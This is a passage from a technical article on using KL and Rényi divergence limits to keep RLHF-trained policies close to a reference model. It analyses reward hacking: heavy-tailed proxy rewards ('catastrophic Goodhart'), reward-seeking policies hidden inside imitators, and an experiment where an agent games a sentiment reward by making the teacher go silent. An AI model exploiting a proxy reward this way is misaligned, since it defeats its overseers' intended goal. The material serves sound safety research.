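The KL bound falls so slowly because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Giving the event probability p adds roughly p·ln(p/q) to the divergence. If the event becomes a thousand times rarer under Q, that term rises by only 6.9p, and a modest cut in p offsets the increase. At order two, the event contributes p²/q inside the logarithm. Making q a thousand times smaller multiplies that contribution by a thousand, so p has to fall by a factor of about 32 to offset it. At order infinity, the bound caps p/q itself, so p has to fall as fast as q does.

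A tighter proof would not remove this weakness of KL, because a policy with a KL divergence of 0.73 can produce a one-in-a-billion event 4.4 percent of the time by taking a little probability from everything else.

The Hölder bound is also close to the best possible. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) constructs a P that nearly reaches it by multiplying the probability of everything inside E by one constant and everything outside E by another. With the order-two divergence of the example, this P gives the exploit a probability of 0.104, compared with the upper bound of 0.109.

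Bounding an event's probability from below takes the opposite direction of divergence. Exchanging P and Q in Hölder's bound and rearranging gives

$$P(E) \ge Q(E)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\,e^{-D_\alpha(Q\|P)}.$$

In the example, D_2(Q‖P) is 0.50, so ordinary responses, which had probability 0.9, must keep a probability of at least 0.49. Their actual probability is 0.5. A developer can use this inequality to show that a model has not lost some desirable behaviour.

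### Average reward and average loss

Most outcomes aren't simply harmful or harmless, so the same argument is worth having for a general loss f that is never negative. Hölder's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le e^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha}\left(\mathbb{E}_Q\big[f^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\big]\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

The bound raises the loss to the power α/(α − 1), the conjugate exponent of α. At order infinity the power is 1, so knowing the average loss under Q is enough. At order two it is 2, and the bound uses the mean square of the loss. At order 1.1 it is 11, and rare, very large losses under Q can make the eleventh moment enormous or infinite. Lower orders restrict the policy less, so the guarantee requires more knowledge about the tail of the loss.

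If the loss never exceeds M, the average loss under Q is enough at any order above one. In that case f^(α/(α−1)) is at most M^(1/(α−1))·f, and Mansour and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \left(e^{D_\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha} M^{1/\alpha}.$$

At order two there is a sharper version that also works for rewards of either sign. The change in any average is the covariance of w and f under Q, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of w is the chi-squared divergence, so

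$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(P\|Q)\,\mathrm{Var}_Q(f)}.$$

For the exploit's probability, this bound gives 0.105, slightly better than Hölder's 0.109. If the true reward is 0 for an ordinary response, 1 for a good one and −10 for an exploit, the bound allows the average reward to fall by up to 1.44, but it actually falls by 0.69. The bound holds with equality only when the reward is a linear function of w, which it isn't here because the good responses have also become more common.

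If the reward lies between −M and M, KL also limits the rise in its average, to at most M·√(2·KL). Mroueh (2024) derives this bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). Mroueh adds that most reward models have no such limit M, because their last layer outputs an unrestricted number. Even for bounded rewards, Pinsker's inequality is a poor tool for rare harms, because it allows the same change in probability, 0.60 in the example, whether Q(E) is one in ten or one in a billion.

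### The exponential-utility bound

An average treats ten losses of 1 as equivalent to one loss of 10. Someone who fears large losses more than that might judge a random loss ℓ by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\ell}],$$

the loss that a person with exponential utility would regard as equally bad if it were certain. The number λ is the degree of risk aversion. For λ near zero the formula gives the ordinary average, and as λ grows it approaches the worst case.

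Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, show how this quantity changes when the true distribution P differs from the model Q that someone used to calculate it. In the notation used here, for α above 1,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda\ell}] \le \frac{1}{\lambda'}\Big(\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\lambda'\ell}] + D_\alpha(P\|Q)\Big), \qquad \lambda' = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\lambda.$$

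This is Hölder's inequality again, with e^(λℓ) in place of f. To guarantee a result under P at risk aversion λ, an evaluator has to test under Q at the higher risk aversion λ′, which is 2λ at order two. Suppose λ is 1, an exploit has a loss of 5, and everything else has a loss of 0. Under P, the average loss is only 0.5, but the risk-adjusted loss is 2.76, and the order-two bound on it is 2.81.

KL has a well-known inequality of the same general shape,

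$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

Setting f to ln(1/Q(E)) on the event E and 0 elsewhere reproduces the logarithmic event bound, up to a tiny correction. But the left-hand side of the KL inequality is an ordinary average under P. Atar and colleagues explain that the inequality therefore does not help with rare events, where the quantity of interest is an exponential average, because bounding one exponential average by another requires a Rényi divergence of order above one.

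Their bound also yields Hölder's event bound as a limiting case, and one of their examples shows how tight it can be. Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, starts at 0 and exceeds 4 within one unit of time with probability 6.3 in 100,000. Suppose the real process also has an unknown drift that never exceeds 0.1 in size. The divergence of order α is then at most 0.005α. Order 2 guarantees only that the probability is below 800 in 100,000, but order 44 lowers that limit to 9.8 in 100,000. With a constant drift of 0.1, the true probability is 9.4 in 100,000.

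### Reweighting test data

These bounds cover the worst P within a given divergence. Someone who has both a particular P and labelled examples from Q can do better. Suppose a safety team has had people grade N responses from the old model and wants to estimate the average grade of a new one without collecting more. If the team can compute w for each response x_i, importance weighting gives

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N w(x_i)\,f(x_i),$$

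whose expected value is exactly the average of f under P. The method assumes that a given response would get the same grade whichever model wrote it.

The drawback is that the estimate can have high variance. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) shows that if |f| never exceeds M, the variance is at most M²·exp(D_2)/N. A plain average of N·exp(−D_2) responses drawn from P would have the same guarantee, so N·exp(−D_2) is called the effective sample size. In the example exp(D_2) is 11.9, so 1,000 graded responses from the old model give the same variance bound as about 84 from the new one.

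In practice people estimate the effective sample size from the weights they have, as the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) points out that a low value is a sign that more data may be needed. A high value is less informative. Among 1,000 responses from Q there is a 37 percent chance of no exploit at all. The remaining weights are all 0.56 or 4.04, and the estimated effective sample size comes out at about 430. The estimate looks best precisely when the sample has missed the outcome that matters. (There is one clue. The weights should average 1, and without the exploit they average about 0.9. People who divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which is common when w is known only up to a constant, lose that clue.)

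Metelli and colleagues also give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \ge \hat\mu - M\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,e^{D_2}}{\delta N}}.$$

They train policies for control tasks by maximising a lower bound of this form, in which the D_2 term penalises a policy for moving away from the data. When moving the policy further no longer raises the bound, the algorithm collects new data. Maximising the estimate alone would put as much probability as possible on the best outcome in the sample, where the estimate is least reliable. In the running example, with 10,000 responses, f between 0 and 1, and 95 percent confidence, the subtracted term is 0.15.

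Whether D_2 gives the right sample size depends on what the estimate is for. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient when log w stays close to its average for outcomes drawn from P. This can be far fewer than exp(D_2), the count based on variance. If Q is 100 tosses of a fair coin and P is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, exp(KL) is roughly 10^16 and exp(D_2) is roughly 3 × 10^21. Both are impractical, but the second is about 300,000 times larger. The outcomes that inflate the variance are so improbable, even under P, that a typical estimate is accurate without them.

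For a rare harm, an estimate of zero would be close to the truth in absolute terms but useless. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that getting the ratio of estimate to truth near 1 for an event E takes a sample size of about the exponential of the KL divergence from Q to P *conditioned on E*. By data processing, this is never less than 1/Q(E), so reweighting still requires having seen the event under Q. For the exploit, this sample size is 1,000, whereas exp(KL) is 2 and exp(D_2) is 11.9.

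The divergence of order two adds up across independent parts, so it can become large for long outputs. If each of 1,000 tokens contributed an independent 0.01, the total would be 10, and a million responses would have an effective sample size of about 45. *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale* (2026) describes the same effect in physics simulations, where D_2 grows with the volume because it adds up the same small error across regions, and notes that large-scale quantities may still be accurate. Similarly, a model's refusal rate may have changed little even if the effective sample size for whole responses is tiny, but weights on whole responses are a bad way to measure that change.

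### Learning from one distribution and deploying on another

Test data often come from several sources. Mansour and colleagues consider k source distributions, each with its own predictor whose average loss on that source is at most ε. Averaging the predictors with fixed weights can give the wrong answer half the time on a mixture of the sources, even if every predictor is perfect on its own source. They instead weight the predictors separately for each input, according to how likely each source was to produce it. For a suitable mixture of the sources, the resulting loss on a new distribution P satisfies the bounded-loss inequality above, with ε as the loss under Q and the divergence measured from P to the nearest mixture. If P is a mixture of the sources, that divergence is zero and the loss is at most ε.

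Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn to learning a predictor from weighted data. For one fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, m training examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss exceeds the weighted training loss by at most

$$\frac{2\,e^{D_\infty}\ln(1/\delta)}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,e^{D_2}\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The largest ratio appears only in the term that shrinks like 1/m, so the D_2 term dominates for large samples. With the divergences of the example, 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the largest-ratio term is 0.02 and the D_2 term is 0.084. A standard bound that uses only the largest ratio gives 1.36, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. If the predictor is chosen from a finite set, the logarithm of the set's size is added to ln(1/δ).

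The error itself depends on the order-two divergence. Cortes and colleagues show that if the class contains a predictor that is always wrong and the sample size meets a mild condition, then there is a fixed, though small, probability that some predictor's weighted loss differs from its true loss by at least √(χ²/4m).

"Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting" also covers unbounded weights, provided D_2 is finite, but the rate slows from m^(−1/2) to m^(−3/8). For example, two normal distributions with equal variance and slightly different means have an infinite D_∞ but a tiny D_2. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, points out that the huge weights in this case occur only where both distributions have almost no probability.

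An infinite D_2 also causes problems in practice. Cortes and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two-dimensional data from one mixture of Gaussians, reweighted towards another. Their theory requires a finite D_2, which here means the source's standard deviation must be more than about 0.71 times the target's. The classifier learned fairly quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 its error stayed near 50 percent even with 5,000 training examples, because a few extreme points carried nearly all the weight.

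### Coverage

In RLHF the thing learned from Q is often the reward itself. Suppose the squared error of a reward model r̂ averages ε² under Q. By the Hölder bound at order two,

$$\mathbb{E}_P|\hat r - r| \le \sqrt{e^{D_2(P\|Q)}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the reward model's only error is overrating the exploit by 3, then ε² is 0.009, which looks excellent. The average error under P is 0.3, and the bound gives 0.33.

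In offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset, exp(D_2) is called the coverage coefficient. It is the average of w under P that Huang and colleagues use to measure coverage. A stricter coefficient in the same literature is the largest ratio, exp(D_∞).

The squared error ε² typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so keeping the error under P fixed requires n to grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient, exp(D_2). The algorithm determines which policy's coefficient matters. A cautious algorithm, which penalises policies that the data cover poorly, can have a guarantee that depends on the coefficient of the good policy it is compared against. Huang and colleagues call this single-policy concentrability. A greedy algorithm, which simply maximises the learned reward, needs data that cover every policy it might choose. In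 the example, the worst-covered policy always produces the exploit and has a coefficient of 1,000. If the goal is to do as well as P, whose coefficient is 11.9, the greedy algorithm's guarantee requires about 84 times as much data as the cautious algorithm's.

With many prompts, the coefficient averages the density ratio over prompts before the logarithm is taken. Suppose 99 percent of prompts have no divergence and the remaining 1 percent have a D_2 of 10. The average D_2 is 0.1, which would imply a coefficient of about 1.1, but the actual coefficient is about 221. The average divergence per prompt can therefore hide very poor coverage.

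### Outcomes with zero or unknown probability

If P can produce an outcome that Q never does, every divergence of order one or more is infinite and the upper bounds above give no information. Importance weighting fails less visibly, because it estimates the outcome's frequency as exactly zero whatever the sample size. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference gives every response positive probability, which language models normally do because they give some probability to every token.

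For language models, the more common difficulty is that nobody knows Q(E). Each event bound depends on it, and testing can only give an upper bound. If 10,000 responses from Q contain no exploit, then with 95 percent confidence Q(E) is below about 3 in 10,000. With the divergences from the example, P(E) is then at most 0.03 by the order-infinity bound, 0.06 by the order-two bound and 0.175 by the KL bound. To certify that P produces a catastrophe less than once in a million responses when the largest ratio is 100, a team would need about 300 million clean responses from Q. It would also need graders who could recognise the catastrophe, because they would count any harmful response they missed as clean.

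Deployment changes the prompts as well as the policy. The density ratio for a prompt and its response is the ratio for the prompt times the ratio for the response given the prompt. A developer can compute the response ratio from the two models, but the prompt ratio depends on what users will ask, and Shalizi notes that estimating such a ratio is as hard as estimating a probability density. A divergence between two models on a set of test prompts omits the prompt ratio.

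## Order one: the KL penalty and where it fails

A short calculation shows why the best policy under a KL penalty has a density ratio proportional to exp(r̂/β). Define

$$P^*(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{\hat r/\beta}\big].$$

Taking logarithms gives r̂ = β ln(P*/Q) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy P,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \beta\ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|P^*).$$

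Only the last term depends on P. It is zero when P equals P* and lowers the total otherwise, so P* is the best policy. Under P*, each extra β of proxy reward multiplies a response's odds relative to any other response by e. This assumes that Z is finite, which is not true of every reward distribution.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that reinforcement learning algorithms before RLHF used KL limits to keep a policy near the one that had collected the data, so that estimates of each action's value stayed reliable. In RLHF, the penalty also has to limit the damage from errors in the reward itself, which is harder. Researchers have proposed many other ways to restrain the policy, but Lambert notes that most of them disappeared by the next generation of models in the same line of research.

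### Reward gains and the square root of KL

How much reward a given KL divergence can buy depends on the tails of the reward under Q. A reward r is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in the sense that

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}_Q r)}\big] \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every } \lambda.$$

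For such a reward, Mroueh shows that every policy P satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\big| \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)}.$$

The proof starts from the inequality E_P[f] ≤ KL + ln E_Q[e^f], which is the identity above with β = 1 and its last term dropped. Setting f to λ(r − E_Q[r]), with λ positive, gives

$$\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]\big) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

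Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which minimizes the right-hand side, gives the bound on the gain. Replacing r with −r gives the same bound on the loss.

If the reward is normally distributed under Q, P* achieves the bound exactly. A KL divergence of two nats then gives a gain of 2σ, and eight nats gives 4σ. No training algorithm can exceed these gains at the same divergence. Rewards with somewhat heavier tails, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, allow an extra gain proportional to the KL divergence itself.

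Mroueh derived the bound to explain an experimental pattern. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that the gain in proxy reward grew like the square root of the KL divergence, both in reinforcement learning and when they kept the best-scoring of several responses. Mroueh also offers an explanation for the later fall in their gold score. If the proxy overrates responses by an amount that grows at least linearly with the divergence, the bound on the true gain becomes a square root minus a linear term, which rises and then falls. The explanation is only as convincing as this assumption, which already includes the proxy getting worse as the policy moves away.

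The square-root bound uses the reward's tails under Q only. In work later published with Apoorva Nitsure, Mroueh tightens it by using the tails under P as well. For any order α between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r] \le \sqrt{2\big((1-\alpha)\sigma_P^2+\alpha\sigma_Q^2\big)\,\frac{D_\alpha(P\|Q)}{\alpha}}.$$

The theorem requires the reward to be sub-Gaussian under both distributions, with parameter σ_Q under the reference Q and σ_P under the optimised policy P, although the proof uses only the lower tail under P. As α approaches 1, the bound becomes the KL bound, and as α approaches 0, it becomes √(2σ_P²·KL(Q‖P)).

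Suppose optimisation moves a normally distributed reward from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The KL bound on the gain is 1.28, the order-one-half bound is 1.25, and the limit at order zero is 1.18. The lower orders tighten the bound modestly, but a developer can calculate the improvement only after training, because it depends on σ_P, the reward's standard deviation under the trained policy.

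The condition on P cannot be dropped. Suppose P behaves like Q 99 percent of the time and otherwise gives a response with proxy reward t. Its divergence of order one-half is at most 0.0101 for every t, but its average reward grows without bound as t does. The formula still holds because σ_P grows with t. For the same reason, a limit on a divergence of order below one is a poor substitute for a KL limit. It permits every policy that a KL limit of the same size permits, and more, although Mroueh suggests that it might lead to a lower reward ceiling.

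### Heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask what happens when the error has heavy tails. Their main theorem says that if a quantity X has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under Q, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a distribution P with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[X] > M \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) < \varepsilon.$$

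The proof gives a small amount of extra probability to extreme values. In a slightly simplified form, P follows Q with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it draws from the part of Q where X exceeds a threshold t:

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,Q + \varepsilon\,Q(\,\cdot\mid X>t).$$

KL divergence is convex in P, so the divergence of this mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its two parts. Q has zero divergence from itself, and Q conditioned on X > t has a divergence of ln(1/Q(X > t)). So

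$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) \le \varepsilon\ln\frac{1}{Q(X>t)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_P[X] \ge \varepsilon t,$$

where the second inequality assumes that X is never negative. Raising the reward by εt therefore costs at most ε times the logarithm of the tail's rarity. In a heavy-tailed distribution that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so reward gets cheaper the further out the policy goes.

Take Q(X > t) = exp(−√t), for which the average under Q is 2. The KL divergence is then at most ε√t.

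| Threshold t | ε | KL divergence (nats) | Average of X under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.944 | 104 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.992 | 1,004 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 10,004 |

The average grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while the divergence stays below one nat. The divergence can even shrink as the average grows. With ε = t^(−3/4), the divergence is at most t^(−1/4) and the average is at least t^(1/4), so as t grows the divergence goes to zero and the average goes to infinity. With the light tail exp(−t), by contrast, such a mixture with a divergence of one nat raises the average by at most 1.7, whatever the threshold.

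Raising β, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, does not help either. For a heavy-tailed proxy, the normalising constant Z is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. However large β is, some mixture that reaches far enough into the tail gains more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty. Rényi divergences of order above one are far larger for these mixtures.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. A model writes a response by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any distribution over responses corresponds to some policy over tokens. When the proxy is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but no better true reward than the reference. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes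 a target.

The catastrophe here is that optimisation achieves nothing. A light-tailed true reward can't fall far when the KL divergence is tiny, for the same reason that it can't rise far. But the theorem also applies to losses, so if the harm done by a bad action is heavy-tailed, a policy almost identical to Q in KL can have an arbitrarily large average loss. An earlier post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, says that the result guarantees nothing about a heavy-tailed true reward. One commenter expected both the error and the true reward to be extremely heavy-tailed, and concluded that the outcome would be unpredictable.

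The theorem also proves only that the bad policies exist, and training might well produce a different policy. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, and the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the proxy reward is large, making exploits more extreme raises it substantially, and the policy loses less proxy reward by lowering quality to stay within the budget than by exploiting less often.

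### Light tails and dependent errors

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, KL-penalised optimisation works. P* multiplies Q by exp(r̂/β), which is exp(r/β) times exp(error/β). Because the two are independent, the policy tilts the true reward exactly as it would if there were no error. As β falls, the average true reward rises towards its maximum, or without limit if it has none. (This needs both tails to be thinner than exponential, or Z becomes infinite at small β.)

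Independence does a lot of work in this argument. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the error is zero except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. There the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of true reward, but nearly all the very high proxy scores come from mediocre responses with lucky errors. However high a proxy score one demands, the average true reward levels off. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because among the mediocre responses the better ones need less luck.)

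A similar dependence may explain the Gao experiments, where the true score fell even though reward models generally look light-tailed. A policy that selects for high error may also select for features that people actively dislike. Kwa and colleagues prefer this explanation, but also mention that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the public ones they tested.

Heavy-tailed errors can also cause trouble without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider accepting a response only if its proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average true reward of accepted responses returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. The distribution of accepted responses has the same Rényi divergence from the reference at every order. Limiting the divergence at any order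 would therefore cap the threshold, but it would not make the accepted responses better.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards on random tokens and Starling's rewards on the Llama text looked roughly normal. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

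Random samples reveal little about extremes, so they also used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward. With the same divergence, a policy could produce only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses. This is decent evidence that gibberish is not a low-divergence way to exploit Starling. It is weaker evidence about fluent exploits, because the search ignored how probable the text was.

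Zhang and colleagues came to a similar view in 2026. They found that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to transform the scores or add noise to study heavy tails. The theorem therefore describes a risk that nobody has yet shown in a standard reward model. Rewards from other sources may be heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent's natural reward is profit, and financial returns are known to have heavy tails. Clipping the returns to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but as Kwa and colleagues point out, the agent would then have no reason to care about the size of a huge loss.

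### When the reference is an imitation

The KL penalty can also fail when the reward is bounded, if the reference model imitates a trusted demonstrator. Such a model can give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because training only keeps the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator small. A policy close to the imitator can therefore take those actions too, which makes its divergence from the demonstrator infinite.

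The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how even an ideal learner would make this kind of error. The learner considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. It gives each program an initial weight that halves with every additional bit of length, then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the demonstrations. Its own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Theorists call this Solomonoff induction, an idealisation of very careful, open-minded prediction.

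For any simple event that has never happened, such as the year turning to 2031, every program that describes the demonstrator has a slightly longer counterpart that behaves identically until the event and then acts to maximize reward. The two programs make the same predictions until the event, so no earlier data can separate them. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer programs therefore still hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when the event occurs.

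After the event, a policy that seeks near-maximal reward has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of the agent's life. The total stays this small because switching adds to the divergence only once, and the policy's later behavior adds almost nothing.

How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ. The extra instructions must describe the reward function, the event, the search for a good policy, and a number that sets the target reward. Summing rewards and describing a simple event both take very little code. It is harder to judge how much code the number needs, because it depends on the probability the imitator gave to the whole history so far, though one can adjust the target to make the number simpler.

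More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, as the reference. In each conversation, an agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote a student's. A separate sentiment model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens.

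The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer constrained it, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then built the policy so that its KL divergence over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the sentiment model scored the empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so maintaining it added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used almost the whole budget on the same strategy and managed it only part of the time.

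GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred Mixtral's unoptimised teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the KL penalty for this behaviour would be larger if it were measured against human conversations instead of Mixtral. Always following a pattern that appears in one in 22,000 conversations incurs a penalty of 10 nats, and they doubt that real teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence even that often. This is a guess, since nobody measured the frequency. The experiment is also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. And silence was simple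 for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that reward-seeking is simple in general. It does show an agent adopting a bad but simple habit within a fairly small KL budget.

### Whether a higher order would help

The theorem is about KL, but its proof bounds the density ratio itself. Over any stretch of actions with no new observations, the imitator assigns each sequence at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy assigns it. The ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's therefore never exceeds 2^Δ, so the divergence is at most 0.69Δ nats at every order, including infinity, and any larger budget allows the policy at every order. The same is probably true of the silent teacher. If the agent's behaviour is close to Mixtral's conditioned on silence, its divergence is about the same at every order, and a budget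 of 20 nats at order infinity would allow it too.

With a smaller budget, the order matters a great deal. Suppose the imitator gives the unwanted behaviour a probability of 2^(−30), about one in a billion, and the budget is 10 nats. A KL limit lets the policy choose that behaviour up to 51 percent of the time. A limit of order two allows it up to 0.45 percent of the time, and a limit of order infinity about twice in 100,000. Higher orders therefore restrict how much the policy can amplify the imitator's mistake, but they cannot correct it, because even an unoptimised imitator would sometimes do what the demonstrator never does.

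Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. If the set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. The same holds at every Rényi order, since lowering the reference probability Q can only raise the density ratios.

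Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, even approximately, and the agent may ask for help often at first. It is also unclear how much such an agent could achieve. One commenter on the paper objected that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would not have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance.

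In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids untested schemes because it has a lot to lose.

### The case for keeping KL

Cohen and colleagues find KL much better than total variation distance, which measures the largest change in the probability of any event. They do not conclude that KL is the wrong divergence. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest proxy value, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

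Because the KL of a response is exactly the sum of its per-token terms, a developer can also track the running total as the model writes. The total is more useful to monitor than the per-token average. Twenty nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.08 nats per token, which sounds negligible, but it was enough to make the teacher go silent.

KL is also easy to estimate from samples, but only when no rare response dominates the average. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, one response in 10,000 accounts for essentially all of the 0.999 nats of divergence. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 90 percent chance of containing no such response, in which case the estimated KL divergence is −0.0001 nats.

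## Order two: chi-squared constraints

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, an objective with a KL penalty has no maximum, however large β is. A chi-squared penalty restores the maximum whenever the proxy's variance under Q is finite. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(P\|Q), \qquad \chi^2(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q[(w-1)^2] = \mathbb{E}_P[w]-1.$$

The last form shows that the penalty depends on the average density ratio over the policy's own outputs, whereas KL uses the average log ratio. The factor of one half makes the two penalties agree when the policy is close to Q, so a given β is equally strict under both in that range.

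At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must not raise the objective. This requires r̂ − β(w − 1) to be the same for every response the policy uses, which gives

$$w(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where λ is the number that makes w average to 1 under Q. The density ratio therefore grows linearly with the proxy reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Responses that score below λ disappear altogether.

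In the running example, take β = 1 and the proxy scores for which the KL penalty produces P.

| Outcome | Proxy score | Q | Best policy, KL | Best policy, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.719 |
| Good | 1.98 | 0.099 | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| Exploit | 5.19 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.006 |

The chi-squared policy also produces fewer good responses, but mostly because of the choice of β. Lowering β to 0.585 brings good responses back to 40 percent, and the exploit still stays below 1 percent. The difference between the two penalties is larger when the reward model is badly wrong. Doubling the exploit's score raises its probability to 95 percent under the KL penalty, but only to 1.1 percent under the chi-squared penalty with β = 1.

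The heavy-tailed reward from the previous section has a variance of 20 under Q. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 2, the best policy raises the mean reward from 2 to 12. A hard limit on χ², or equivalently on D_2, has a solution of the same form, with the limit determining β.

### Pessimism about thin data

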